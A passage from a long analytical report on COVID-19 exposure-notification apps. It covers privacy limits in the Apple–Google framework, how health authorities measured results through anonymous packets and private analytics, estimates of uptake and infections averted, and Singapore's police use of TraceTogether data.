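| The app can check for matches only a few times a day | The operating system, with an exception for test accounts on Android |
| The app confirms a diagnosis before an upload | Apple's and Google's approval of apps |
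| The app does not report matches to a server | Apple's and Google's approval of apps |

Buzzell writes that an app "cannot" send contact data to a central server. Hoepman shows that an app is able to send matches to one but is not allowed to. He calls this protection procedural and adds that Apple could have achieved the same protection without the framework by controlling which apps could use Bluetooth.

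Hoepman also worries about Apple and Google themselves. They wrote the code that generates the keys, so users have to trust that the keys are random and that nobody will secretly copy them. An iPhone owner can switch exposure notification off but cannot remove it from the operating system, where it would remain after the pandemic. He imagines a government placing a transmitter at a clinic or a café and adding the transmitter's keys to the list of infected users' keys. Any phone with a cooperating app would then report that its owner had been there. Police could do the same with the keys from a murder victim's phone to find out who had been nearby.

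Hoepman is right that the framework alone does not prevent a centralized app, but the remaining technical limits still make abuse harder to hide. The operator of a ROBERT server could keep contact records without changing anything that users can see. Under the Apple–Google framework, a government would have to get an app with the reporting function past the companies' review and onto millions of phones, where researchers could examine it. Even then, it could learn only about contacts with people whose keys were on the list, and only from the previous two weeks, because phones delete older records.

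In April 2021 Apple and Google enforced one of their conditions against a government. The app for England and Wales let people check in to pubs, restaurants and other venues by scanning a poster, and stored the visits on the phone. As these venues reopened, the government prepared an update that would ask users who tested positive to share their list of visits, so that others who had been there could get a warning. Apple and Google blocked the update because they had promised that apps using the framework would not share location data.

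The government had a good reason for the change. A contact tracer had to interview a patient before a venue warning could go out, and Fraser says this step left the feature underused. The update would also have asked patients to share the data. Apple and Google's refusal therefore supports both the claim that the limits were binding and the complaint that nobody could overrule the companies when a limit did harm.

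The dispute is weaker evidence that the limits would hold everywhere. They rested on a decision by Apple and Google, and Hoepman points out that both companies have given way to governments before. Apple removed apps from its store and moved Chinese customers' cloud data to servers in China. Britain could not make the companies change their rule, but a government with more power over their business might.

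## What health authorities could measure without seeing individual data

DP-3T's designers left out research data and hotspots for several reasons. Troncoso and colleagues argued that location data are highly sensitive and very hard to publish without exposing people. Tracking patients to catch the few who broke isolation would have taken away everyone else's privacy. They thought it was the wrong time to add research as a second purpose for an untested technology, and any extra data sharing would have invalidated their analysis of the system's security. They left open how much data apps might share with researchers later.

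The apps' design left health authorities with little ability to measure results. By March 2021, Virginia had about 2 million phones in its system and had counted almost 26,000 warnings, according to Stateline's *For States’ Covid Contact Tracing Apps, Privacy Tops Utility* (2021). But officials did not know where the exposures had happened or whether the people warned were isolating. In North Carolina, where people had downloaded the app 785,000 times, health official Sam Gibbs said there were "a lot of soft outcomes to this that we can't really measure." Ryan Calo, a law professor and longtime critic of the apps, said their designers had "sacrificed the ability to effectively measure if it worked."

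Authorities recovered some of this information in different ways. England and Wales collected anonymous data packets from every phone, Germany asked users to donate data, and several American states used a system from Apple and Google that showed them only totals.

### Anonymous packets from the NHS app

Every working copy of NHS COVID-19 sent a packet of data to a central server at midnight. According to Ferretti and colleagues, the packet recorded whether the app had warned its user that day, and the phone's model and operating system version. It also included the user's local authority and postcode district, an area of about 20,000 people on average. It contained no name or user number.

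When the app warned someone, it also sent a separate packet for each window of up to 30 minutes in which the risk score had exceeded the threshold. These event packets gave the date, length and closeness of the contact, and whether the infected person's level of infectiousness was standard or high. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the app sent the same packets again with a flag, so researchers could tell which exposures were followed by a reported positive test.

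Nothing in the event packets showed which ones came from the same person. If Jonas had spent 70 minutes close to Lena, for example, his phone would have sent three separate packets. Ferretti and colleagues used the daily packets to find cases in which only one person in an area with a given phone model and system version had received a warning that day. They assumed that all matching event packets came from that person and discarded all other event packets, which left them with 60 percent.

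The method also shows that the packets were not fully anonymous, because a few ordinary details were often enough to single out one warned person's phone. These details did not reveal a name, but someone with access to the data who knew a user's phone and postcode might have been able to find that user's warning. Users therefore still depended on the health authority to control access to the data.

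Phones also used the event packets to report matches to a server, which Apple and Google's conditions were supposed to prevent. But according to Kendall and colleagues, the companies and Britain's data protection regulator had approved the app's data collection. So in practice, the companies allowed match reports that did not identify the user.

With these data, officials could see what happened when they adjusted the app. After they changed its settings in October 2020, warnings per reported case rose by a factor of 2.9. They could also check whether warnings reached people at higher risk. Kendall and colleagues compared the odds that a recently warned user would report a positive test with the odds for other users. The ratio peaked at 77 in May 2021 and never fell below 2.4. Some of that peak may reflect more testing, because in late April the app began recommending a test to people it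 warned.

### What 7 million contacts revealed

Ferretti and colleagues used packets without names to test the app's risk score and to measure how the risk of infection grew with time spent near an infected person. The data covered 23 million hours of exposure and 240,000 positive tests reported after a warning. At first, each additional hour of exposure raised the chance of a reported infection by 1.1 percentage points. The risk continued to rise over several days, but more slowly, so people who had already spent days with an infected relative could still benefit from taking precautions.

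The app did not record who lived together, so the researchers counted anyone exposed for at least eight hours in one day as a household contact. These people made up 6 percent of contacts but 41 percent of transmissions. People outside the household who met the infected person on several days made up another 14 percent of contacts and 24 percent of transmissions. Governments had wanted a central server partly to collect this kind of information.

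Troncoso and colleagues warned that proximity data could not show who infected whom. This remained true of any one pair, since a person who tested positive after contact with an infected user might have caught the virus from someone without the app. But across millions of contacts, researchers could use infections among other app users in the same area to estimate the background risk and subtract it.

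Health authorities could not distinguish indoor from outdoor meetings or account for ventilation and immunity, because the packets did not record this information. A person who was warned twice counted as two people. The measured infection rates were also too low, since many infected people never took a test or reported the result.

The study appeared in December 2023. Apple and Google had shut down exposure notifications three months earlier, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*. Ferretti and colleagues believe that with enough preparation, researchers could do such an analysis within weeks of a new pathogen's emergence. The NHS app's developers had not designed its packets for this purpose.

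### Germany's data donation

From March 2021, users of Germany's Corona-Warn-App could choose to donate data about their warnings and test results to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. They could also add their age group and region. The app worked the same for people who declined.

Volunteers may differ from other users, for example by being more careful after a warning, and collecting data from more volunteers would not correct for that. Records of warnings and test results do not show who stayed home between the warning and the test. According to Helmholtz, an association of German research centers, there were no data on how many users who isolated after an alert became infectious.

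### How Apple and Google's private analytics worked

Private analytics give an authority totals across many users but no individual's data. Apple and Google introduced their version in April 2021, eleven months after releasing the exposure-notification framework. Both the state and each user had to opt in. The steps below come from Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021).

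1. The phone turns its data into yes-or-no answers, written as 1 or 0. One might record whether it showed a warning, another whether a risk score fell within a certain range.
2. It adds noise by flipping each answer with a small probability.
3. It splits each answer into two random-looking shares. It encrypts one for a server run by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, and the other for a server run by the National Cancer Institute, part of the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH).
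4. It sends both encrypted shares to Apple or Google, depending on the type of phone. The company checks that they came from a genuine device, removes the internet address and exact upload time, and forwards them in batches. It cannot read either share.
5. ISRG and NIH each add up the shares they receive.
6. MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, combines the two sums and provides the results to the state.

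Suppose three phones report whether they showed a warning (1 for yes, 0 for no). Jonas's and Paul's did, and Mia's did not. In this example, the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 102 counts as 2, though the real system uses a much larger number. Each phone picks a random number as ISRG's share and subtracts it from its answer to get NIH's share.

| Phone | Answer | ISRG's share | NIH's share |
|---|---|---|---|
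| Jonas | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Mia | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Paul | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Sum | 2 | 174, which counts as 74 | 128, which counts as 28 |

MITRE adds 74 and 28 to get 102, which counts as 2, the correct number of warnings. NIH cannot work out Jonas's answer from its share, 64. If ISRG's share is 37, the answer is 1, and if it is 36, the answer is 0. Both are equally likely, because the phone chose ISRG's share at random.

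Each share of an answer looks like a random number, so a hacked phone could submit 5,000 instead of 1 without either server detecting it. Each phone therefore has to prove that its answers are all 0 or 1, the only numbers x for which x(x − 1) = 0.

To do this, the phone constructs a polynomial f that equals its answers at a set of fixed points, and another, g, that equals the answers minus one. It multiplies them to get h, which is zero at all those points if the answers are valid. The servers receive shares of the three polynomials, with h set to zero at the fixed points. They evaluate their shares at a random point r, exchange the results and check that

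f(r) × g(r) = h(r)

If an answer is invalid, the true product is not zero everywhere it should be, so it differs from the h that the servers use. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a check at the random point r almost always catches the invalid answer. The values at r do not reveal the answers. A hacked phone can still report yes when the true answer is no, but this changes a total by only one.

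Users' privacy depended on ISRG and NIH not combining individual shares. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) says the project put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's to keep anyone from reassembling the answers. Because NIH is a federal agency and MITRE works for the government, ISRG was the main obstacle to official misuse.

This separation made the system hard to maintain. Geoghegan, writing for ISRG, explains that corrupted intermediate results by design looked just like valid ones. A full test required two phones to simulate an exposure and at least three organizations to coordinate their servers. The developers also had to build versions of the software with the noise turned off so they could predict the correct result.

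### Correcting for the noise

Even a total can reveal something about an individual. If an outsider knows everyone's answer but Jonas's, subtracting the known answers from the exact total reveals his. Random flips prevent the outsider from being certain, and a simple formula can remove most of their effect from the total. If each phone flips its answer with probability f, the true share of yes answers is approximately:

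true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 phones showed a warning and f is 0.1. On average, 10 of those 100 phones switch to no, leaving 90 yes answers, and 90 of the other 900 switch to yes. The servers count 180 yes answers, or 18 percent, and the formula gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.10, the true share.

The real system used far less noise. Apple and Google set a privacy parameter, ε, to 8, which makes the probability of a flip 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about one in 3,000. If 500 of 100,000 phones showed a warning, the servers would count about 533, and the correction would reduce this to about 500. Apple and Google put the typical error at about six for a total from 100,000 phones.

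So little noise would hardly protect Jonas if someone could read his answer, since the answer would be right 99.97 percent of the time. Most of the protection came from splitting the answers and adding them to many others. Differential privacy, the mathematical standard behind the system, limits how much one person's answer can change the probability of any published result. With ε at 8, one answer can change that probability by a factor of almost 3,000. In a total from 100,000 phones, ε falls below 0.84, which limits the change to a factor of about 2.3, with a one-in-100,000 chance that this stronger guarantee does not hold. With 10,000 phones and the same exception, the proven limit is still 8.00, so states with few users got a much weaker privacy guarantee.

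They also had trouble with small counts. An error of six hardly matters for 500 warnings, but it could make 10 warnings look like 4 or 16. The error also grows with the square root of the number of phones, reaching about 18 with a million phones, whether the true count is 50 or 5,000.

The noise affected real analyses. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) reports large variability in counts below 100. When infections were rare, some of its estimated infection rates fell slightly below zero and had to be rounded up. *Automated Contact Tracing Assessment* (Schiefelbein, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022), a report on work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, notes that states also said the noise made analysis harder when case rates were low.

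### What American states could estimate

Private analytics showed how many users received a warning, how many tapped or dismissed it, and how many entered a code for a positive test within 14 days. They also showed how long warnings took to arrive and how risk scores were distributed, including scores too low to trigger a warning, which the NHS event packets had left out.

The distribution of scores helped states choose their settings. Hankus (2023), in *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA*, describes a tool that used such data to estimate the effect of changing those settings. Private analytics could provide this kind of feedback without central records of individual exposures, although ROBERT's supporters had counted it among the advantages of a central server. By the time of Hankus's presentation, sixteen American jurisdictions and five foreign ones had joined the analytics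 system. The presentation lists "too much privacy" among the original system's drawbacks for health authorities.

Elder and colleagues had to combine several data sources to estimate how many infections Washington's system, WA Notify, prevented between March 2021 and February 2022.

| What they needed to know | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| How many warnings appeared | Private analytics and the server that checked patients' codes |
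| What share of warned users were infected | The same two sources, based on positive tests reported after a warning |
| What share of them quarantined | An online survey of people who opened a warning |
| How many onward infections quarantine could still prevent | Timing data from private analytics, and other studies of how quickly people infect each other |
| How many further cases each infection would have led to | The state's case counts and virus sequencing |

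The code server counted every patient who entered a code, but it could not count warnings, because the phones did the matching. Private analytics counted warnings only among users who opted in, so the researchers had to assume that these users resembled the rest.

The survey was the weakest source. About 56 percent of respondents said they had stayed home for the recommended period or until they got a test result. People who quarantined may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents may have exaggerated. The estimate also did not count any risky plans that people canceled without quarantining. Elder and colleagues therefore tested values from 30 to 80 percent, and this range accounted for most of the uncertainty in their result.

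WA Notify also collected no demographic data. The survey was the only source of information on who used it, and its respondents were more likely than Washington residents in general to be white, non-Hispanic and young. This made it difficult to judge whether the system served all groups equally.

### What remained out of view

Kendall and colleagues had similar difficulties in England and Wales, despite having more detailed packets. They knew how many people the app warned each day, but not how many changed their behavior. So they assumed that warned users cut their risky contacts by 60 percent before the Delta variant spread and by 40 percent afterward, and tested a wide range around both figures.

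Health authorities could estimate the average delay between exposure and warning, but not how long the people warned would have taken to find out without the app. Jonas might already have developed symptoms, or Lena might have called him. A warning that arrived after her call would have added little.

Researchers also could not tell how many people were notified by both the app and a manual tracer, because the app produced no list of names to compare with the tracers' lists. These unknowns help explain why estimates of the cases the app prevented in its first year ranged from 450,000 to 1.4 million.

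Canada had even less data. Its app was fully deployed by December 2020 but did not collect many of the necessary statistics until an update in February 2021. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) could not estimate from the app's data what share of warned users were infected or how well quarantine worked. It used plausible values from studies of the English and Washington systems instead, although Canadians may have behaved differently.

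Some of the missing evidence existed. Schiefelbein and colleagues found that American health agencies were reluctant to publish their totals, or even share them privately, because they feared people would misinterpret incomplete data. Publishing those totals would not have exposed any individual's data.

Other information could be collected by asking people directly instead of through their phones. Schiefelbein and colleagues proposed asking people who came for a test whether the app had warned them in the past 14 days, whether anyone else had told them about an exposure, and whether they had symptoms. The answers, with dates, would have helped measure how much the app's warnings overlapped with manual contact tracing and how much time the app saved.

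## Adoption and effect on infections

Both people in an encounter need the app, so its effect depends heavily on uptake, the share of the population with the app installed and contact tracing switched on. Governments often published downloads instead, which are easier to count and always higher. Sun and colleagues looked for direct data on official apps in 47 places and found it for eight, only four of which had a number of active users.

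### Downloads and active users

New Zealand had the most downloads of the eight relative to its population, at 60 percent. But only 13 percent of the population actively used the app, about one active user for every five downloads. In Switzerland, more than two thirds of downloads led to active use.

| App | Design | Downloads (share of population) | Active users (share of population) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
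| England and Wales | Decentralized | 21 million (35%) | 16.5 million (28%) | Fall 2020 |
| Germany | Decentralized | 31 million (37%) | No figure | To July 2021 |
| Switzerland | Decentralized | 2.4 million (27%) | 1.6 million (19%) | July to September 2020 |
| Canada | Decentralized | 6.6 million (17%) | 3.1 million (8%) | Downloads to July 2021, active users in March 2021 |
| Washington State | Decentralized | 2.0 million (26%) | 1.7 million (about 23%) | Downloads to April 2021, active users in winter 2021–22 |
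| France | Centralized | 25 million (38%) | No figure | To July 2021 |

Sun and colleagues give lower shares for the English and Welsh app, 31 and 24 percent, because they divided by the population of the whole United Kingdom. The table uses the population of England and Wales because Scotland and Northern Ireland had their own apps. Canada's shares are low partly because they are based on the whole country's population, although its app worked in only nine of the thirteen provinces and territories.

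Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) calculated the count of 16.5 million in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* by averaging the number of data packets that phones sent each day in November and early December. They treated it as a lower bound. Kendall and colleagues later reported that some packets from those months were missing and others duplicated. After an update on December 17 fixed the problem, the count settled at about 13.5 million.

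An active user might not be taking part in contact tracing, because a phone with tracing paused still sent its daily packet. Kendall and colleagues estimated that 71 to 88 percent of active users had tracing on, and that this share mostly fell over the year.

Active use rose in spring 2021, when some public venues had to collect visitors' details and scanning a poster with the app was a convenient way to provide them. It peaked in early July at 18 million people, or 38 percent of those over 16. The number with tracing switched on had peaked shortly before, at 13.9 million, or 29 percent. That summer the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic." By late September only 10.6 million people, or 22 percent, still had tracing on. The app's uptake over this period can therefore be reported as 22 or 38 percent, depending on the month and the measure.

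### Why uptake counts twice

Suppose a share u of the population takes part and people mix at random. The chance that both people in an encounter take part is then:

share of contacts covered = u × u

The NHS app covered a contact only if both people were taking part. At its peak, with 29 percent taking part, it therefore covered 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8 percent, of contacts between people over 16. Children could not use the app, so its coverage across the whole population was about 5 percent. Between June and September 2021, the number of participants fell by about a quarter, but the share of contacts covered among people over 16 fell by more than two fifths, from 8.4 to 4.8 percent.

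People do not mix at random, though. Suppose two towns of equal size have no contact with each other, and 50 percent of people take part in one and 8 percent in the other. Average uptake is still 29 percent, but the app covers 25 percent of contacts in the first town and 0.6 percent in the second, or about 13 percent overall. If participants met only one another, the app would cover 29 percent of contacts.

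Wymant and colleagues found that uptake in the middle half of local authorities ranged from 24 to 32 percent of the population. Differences of that size would add less than half a percentage point to the share of contacts covered. Any large benefit from clustering must therefore have come from smaller groups, such as families, friends and coworkers who installed the app together. Notifications within households added little, because people who live together usually hear about a positive test anyway.

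The clustering of app users also left some people with less protection. Use was higher in areas that were more rural, had less poverty and had larger local economies, so the app probably covered fewer contacts in poorer areas, even where many people were catching the virus.

### Two estimates for fall 2020

Wymant and colleagues estimated how many cases the NHS app prevented between its launch on September 24 and the end of December 2020. They first built a model that multiplies five numbers for each day:

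cases averted = warnings × share of warned people infected × share of their transmission still preventable × effect of quarantine × size of the chain of infections each would have started

The app sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people who got one later reported a positive test, which implies that the app warned roughly 102,000 infected people. The rate among close contacts found by manual tracers was similar, at 6.9 percent.

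The effect of quarantine was mostly a guess. In one set of British surveys, only 11 percent of people said they had followed the quarantine rules properly, while others found that more than 80 percent had. Wymant and colleagues chose values in between. They assumed that 45.5 percent of warned people quarantined perfectly and that another 31 percent did so imperfectly, which halved the infections they caused. Under these assumptions, quarantine reduced the infections caused by warned people by 61 percent (0.455 + 0.31 × 0.5).

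The model's central estimate was 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. That is almost three averted cases for each infected person who received a warning, because the estimate also includes people their contacts would later have infected.

For their second method, which made no assumptions about quarantine, Wymant and colleagues compared neighboring local authorities to see whether those with more app users had fewer cases. They adjusted for poverty, local economic output and how rural each area was. But careful people may be more likely both to install an app and to avoid infection. The data showed signs of this problem, because app uptake was associated with case numbers from before the app existed. The researchers therefore compared only neighbors with similar case numbers before the launch, and the association with earlier cases disappeared.

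After these adjustments, each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3 percent fewer cases. This implies that an area with 28 percent uptake had about 26 percent fewer cases than it would have had with 15 percent. Wymant and colleagues used 15 percent as their baseline and assumed that the app had almost no effect below that level. Across all areas, they estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases (95 percent confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000).

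England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in the period, so the model implies that the app prevented 13 percent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, and the comparison of areas implies 24 percent. Either figure would be a large effect for a phone app. The corresponding estimates of deaths prevented were 4,200 and 8,700.

The higher estimate may include some effects of caution unrelated to the app. It may also include a benefit that the model leaves out, if users kept their distance from others because they knew the app might tell them to quarantine. Wymant and colleagues thought the true figure was probably between the two estimates.

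In the model, raising uptake by 20 percentage points everywhere during November and December would have cut the remaining cases by another 24 percent. Over the same period, raising adherence to quarantine by 20 points would have cut them by 6.8 percent, and getting test results a day sooner would have cut them by 3.6 percent.

### The October 2020 threshold change

A new version of the app on October 29, 2020 lowered the risk threshold, which raised warnings per reported case by a factor of 2.9. This change is the closest thing to an experiment in any of the evaluations, because if warnings prevent infections, the app's effect should have grown too. Kendall and colleagues point out that the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

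The 2.8 comes from the model and is weak evidence, because the number of warnings is one of the model's inputs. Nearly tripling that number will nearly triple the result whether or not anyone stays home. The 2.4 is much more informative because it comes from the comparison of neighboring areas, which does not use the number of warnings and could have shown no increase.

Wymant and colleagues also grouped areas in other ways. The table shows the estimated percentage reduction in cases for each extra percentage point of uptake, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the statistical comparisons and the sensitivity range for the model.

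| Analysis | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.49) | 0.93 (0.46 to 1.24) |
| Matched neighbors | 1.09 (0.04 to 2.14) | 2.66 (1.75 to 3.56) |
| Clusters of similar areas | −1.05 (−2.08 to −0.04) | 3.34 (2.53 to 4.14) |
| Matched pairs | 5.08 (1.77 to 8.40) | 3.89 (1.05 to 6.74) |
| Matched pairs, adjusted for manual tracing | 4.49 (0.21 to 8.77) | 3.11 (−0.14 to 6.35) |

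The results are mixed. The within-cluster comparison shows a large improvement, but only because its estimate for the period before the change is negative, which would mean that areas with more app users had more cases then. The two matched-pair analyses show a smaller effect after the change than before it. Their confidence intervals are too wide to rule out an increase, but these analyses do not support one.

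The new threshold applied across England and Wales, so no area kept the old one for comparison. A national lockdown began in the following weeks, and the more contagious Alpha variant spread quickly in December. Either could have changed the relationship between app use and cases. The threshold change is decent evidence that the app prevented infections, but it is not enough to determine how many.

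### Estimates over longer periods

Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the app's first full year, when the app sent 7 million warnings after 2.1 million reported cases. They estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), which corresponds to 44,000 fewer hospital cases and 9,600 fewer deaths.

The researchers could not repeat the comparison of neighboring areas for the whole year, because people traveled more once restrictions eased and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections differed from place to place. The estimate of 1 million therefore has no independent check like the one for fall 2020.

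The app had a clear advantage over manual tracing when cases surged because it could process any number of positive tests. Over the full year, manual tracers reached fewer contacts per patient when cases were high. In its first three months, the app warned 4.2 people for each patient who agreed to notify contacts, according to Wymant and colleagues, while manual tracers reached 1.8.

Kendall and colleagues assumed that all other policies and behavior would have been the same without the app. With a million more cases, the government might have tightened restrictions sooner, or people might have become more careful, which would have prevented some of those cases. On the other hand, they gave the app no credit for any change in behavior after someone developed symptoms or learned of the exposure in another way.

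Elder and colleagues used a similar model to estimate that WA Notify averted 64,000 cases in Washington State between March 2021 and February 2022, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000. The state counted about 1.1 million cases in that time. The table multiplies their average inputs for each period, using their estimate that 56 percent of warned people quarantined.

| Period | Warnings | Infected people warned | Of these, quarantined | Infections prevented directly | Average chain | Cases averted |
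|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2021 | 28,000 | 1,036 | 580 | 232 | 11 | 2,600 |
| July to November 2021 | 162,000 | 2,592 | 1,452 | 464 | 27 | 12,500 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | 899,000 | 19,778 | 11,076 | 5,870 | 7 | 41,100 |

The total is about 56,000, rather than the 64,000 that averages give, because Elder and colleagues did the calculation day by day. Only about 6,600 of those cases are infections that quarantined people would have caused directly. The other seven eighths are further down the chain of infection. Nobody observed these later cases, so Elder and colleagues used a model to infer their number from the state's case counts. They say their estimate may be too high, partly because people in these chains might have caught the virus from someone else anyway.

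The published range leaves out much of this uncertainty because it almost entirely reflects doubts about quarantine. Replacing 56 percent with 30 or 80 percent, the values Elder and colleagues tested, changes the estimate from 64,000 to about 34,000 or 91,000, which is almost exactly the published range.

In Canada, Sun and colleagues estimated that COVID Alert averted between 6,284 and 10,894 infections from March to July 2021 in the six provinces they studied, equal to 1.6 to 2.9 percent of the cases those provinces recorded. The range comes entirely from two borrowed assumptions, the share of warned people who are infected and the effectiveness of quarantine. The low estimate uses 5 percent and 45 percent, and the high estimate uses 6 percent and 65 percent. The product of the high pair is 1.73 times that of the low pair, which matches the ratio between the two estimates.

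Newfoundland and Labrador, where 23 percent of people used the app, had by far the best result. The province recorded 439 cases, and the app prevented an estimated 172 to 298 more. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the app works when enough people use it, but the province sent only 564 warnings. If 6 percent of the people warned were infected, the app reached about 34 infected people, and quarantine would have directly prevented about 11 infections. To reach 298, each of those 11 would have to account for about 27 avoided cases. The calculation shows that the app sent more warnings per case where more people used it, but it assumes the effect of those warnings.

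### The evaluators and the public inquiry

Most of the evidence for England and Wales comes from people who worked on the app. Fraser, a senior author of both British evaluations, said in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he "proposed, contributed to the design of, and analysed" the country's digital tracing program. Wymant and colleagues disclose that one of them was the app's lead scientist, two worked for companies with government contracts for it, and eight had advised the health department. The department also paid for some of the research and controlled access to the data.

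The researchers' stake in the app does not make their results wrong. They published their code, reported the analyses that did not fit, and chose cautious values for several inputs. Outsiders would probably have lacked the access and technical knowledge to do the work so early. Still, a check by a second team with no stake in the app would have made the estimates more convincing, especially because the results depended so heavily on judgments about quarantine.

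The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the paper by Wymant and colleagues as evidence in January 2026 and released its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on November 19 that year. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that the apps were hard to access, particularly for digitally excluded groups. It also found that people asked to isolate received too little financial and practical help. The report's nine recommendations include local support plans and better data collection.

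Both problems limit what a warning can achieve, however well the app protects privacy. Wymant and colleagues had likewise argued that quarantine works only with financial support and that underserved communities might need special efforts.

### Results from centralized apps

France's StopCovid app had very poor early results. In the three weeks after its launch in June 2020, people downloaded it about 1.9 million times, but only 68 users reported a positive test and the app warned 14 people. Infections were low that month, so even a good app would have sent few warnings.

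Its successor, TousAntiCovid, reached many more people. The figures that Sun and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison with decentralized apps.

| App | Design | Warnings | Warnings per 1,000 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Decentralized | 1,700,000 | 81 |
| Washington State | Decentralized | 34,501 | 17 |
| Canada | Decentralized | 74,562 | 11 |
| Italy | Decentralized | 101,051 | 8 |
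| France | Centralized | 200,037 | 8 |

France did much worse than England and Wales but about as well as Italy, whose app was decentralized. The figures cover different periods and numbers of infections, and each authority set its own threshold, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But the decentralized apps varied widely, which suggests that matching on phones did not by itself make an app send many warnings.

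Australia's COVIDSafe has a more direct evaluation, because health officials could compare the app's contacts with those found by manual tracers. Vogt and colleagues (2022) examined 619 cases in New South Wales between May and November 2020, of whom 137 used the app. It identified 79 true close contacts, including 17 that manual tracers had missed. Manual tracers found more than 25,000 close contacts in the same period. The app added little because the state had few infections and enough tracers to handle them.

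The evaluation of Norway's first app, Smittestopp, was more favorable. Elmokashfi and colleagues (2021) analyzed encounters among the 12.5 percent of adults whose phones supplied data before Norway stopped using the app. They estimated that its technical efficacy in tracing contacts was 80 percent and that manual tracers could not have identified at least 11 percent of the close contacts it found. The study measured detection and does not show how many infections the app prevented.

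A central server also made evaluation easier in Norway and Australia, where researchers could examine encounters directly. Kendall and colleagues could not tell how many people had been reached by both the decentralized NHS app and manual tracers.

### Did the private design raise uptake?

By July 2021, people had downloaded France's centralized app 25 million times and Germany's decentralized one 31 million times, equal to 38 and 37 percent of the countries' populations. These figures do not support the prediction, made by the academics who campaigned for decentralized apps in April 2020, that people would reject a system capable of surveillance. However, some of the French downloads probably had little to do with tracing, since by then people could also use the app to store vaccination and test certificates.

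Singapore's centralized app had higher uptake than either, passing 70 percent around the end of 2020, after the government announced that people would need the app or a small Bluetooth token to enter shops and workplaces. The figure shows that people would accept the system when they needed it to enter these places, but it is weak evidence that they liked the design.

An app can attract more users by becoming more useful, even if its privacy doesn't change. The app for England and Wales gained millions of active users in 2021 when it became a convenient way to check in to venues. Active use also varied widely among decentralized apps, from 8 percent in Canada to 28 percent in England and Wales.

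Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by asking people in the same country about different designs. In a British study published in 2020, Horvath, Banducci and James showed people pairs of imaginary apps with different features and asked which they would install. Respondents preferred a centralized system run by the NHS to a decentralized one. Reminding some of them about data breaches beforehand made no significant difference. Horvath and colleagues suggest that trust in the NHS eased people's worries about privacy.

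Li and colleagues got a similar result the same year in a survey of 208 Americans. They explained the risks of each design, and most respondents then preferred a central server. Faced with the tradeoff Vaudenay had described, respondents were more willing to let an authority learn users' identities than to let technically skilled users work out who was infected.

These surveys are good evidence that the public did not generally demand a decentralized app. But respondents give up nothing by stating a preference, and actual users may never learn how their app matches contacts. The sample of 208 was small, and trust in the NHS may not carry over to a police force or a less popular government. A central server could also lower uptake indirectly if experts and campaigners attack it in the press, and a survey that just describes two apps would not measure that effect.

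None of these studies isolates the effect of centralization on uptake or infections. Countries with different app designs also differed in their outbreaks, testing systems, quarantine rules, trust in government and app release dates. Elder and colleagues decided against comparing American states with and without an app for a similar reason. The conditions that affected case numbers probably also affected a state's decision to adopt one.

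Apple's restriction on Bluetooth makes the comparison even harder, because a centralized app's poor result may reflect Apple's policy rather than the app's centralized design. Britain came closest to a fair test with its two apps, but its trials compared how well phones detected one another, not how many people would install each app or how many infections it would prevent.

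## Where data leaked or was put to other uses

By the end of 2020, most people in Singapore had the TraceTogether app or token. Ministers had assured them that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, but the police could already demand it for criminal investigations. Decentralized apps kept no central list of contacts that the police could demand. Their main failures were in the software around the protocol, which could expose codes that were supposed to stay on the phone.

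### Singapore's police and TraceTogether

According to Smart Nation's *Factsheet on TraceTogether* (2020), published when the app launched in March, phones would store encounter records in encrypted form, and users could authorize an upload. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data would be used only for contact tracing.

On January 4, 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data too. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data," under the Criminal Procedure Code. The relevant section, which Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes, lets an officer order anyone with access to computer data to produce a copy if the officer considers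 the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The government did not need a new law or a change to the app to give the police this access.

The police had already tried to get TraceTogether data in a murder case in May 2020, a month before Balakrishnan's assurance, but failed because the suspect had not installed the app. According to Mothership (2021), Balakrishnan told Parliament that neither he nor his engineers had thought of police use. An opposition member of Parliament noted in a speech (Workers' Party, 2021) that several ministers had given "blanket assurances" since at least mid-2020.

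The government admitted its mistake but kept police access to the data. In a statement on January 8, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office argued that denying the police the data completely was not in the public interest. It promised a law on the use of the data instead, and Parliament passed one on February 2.

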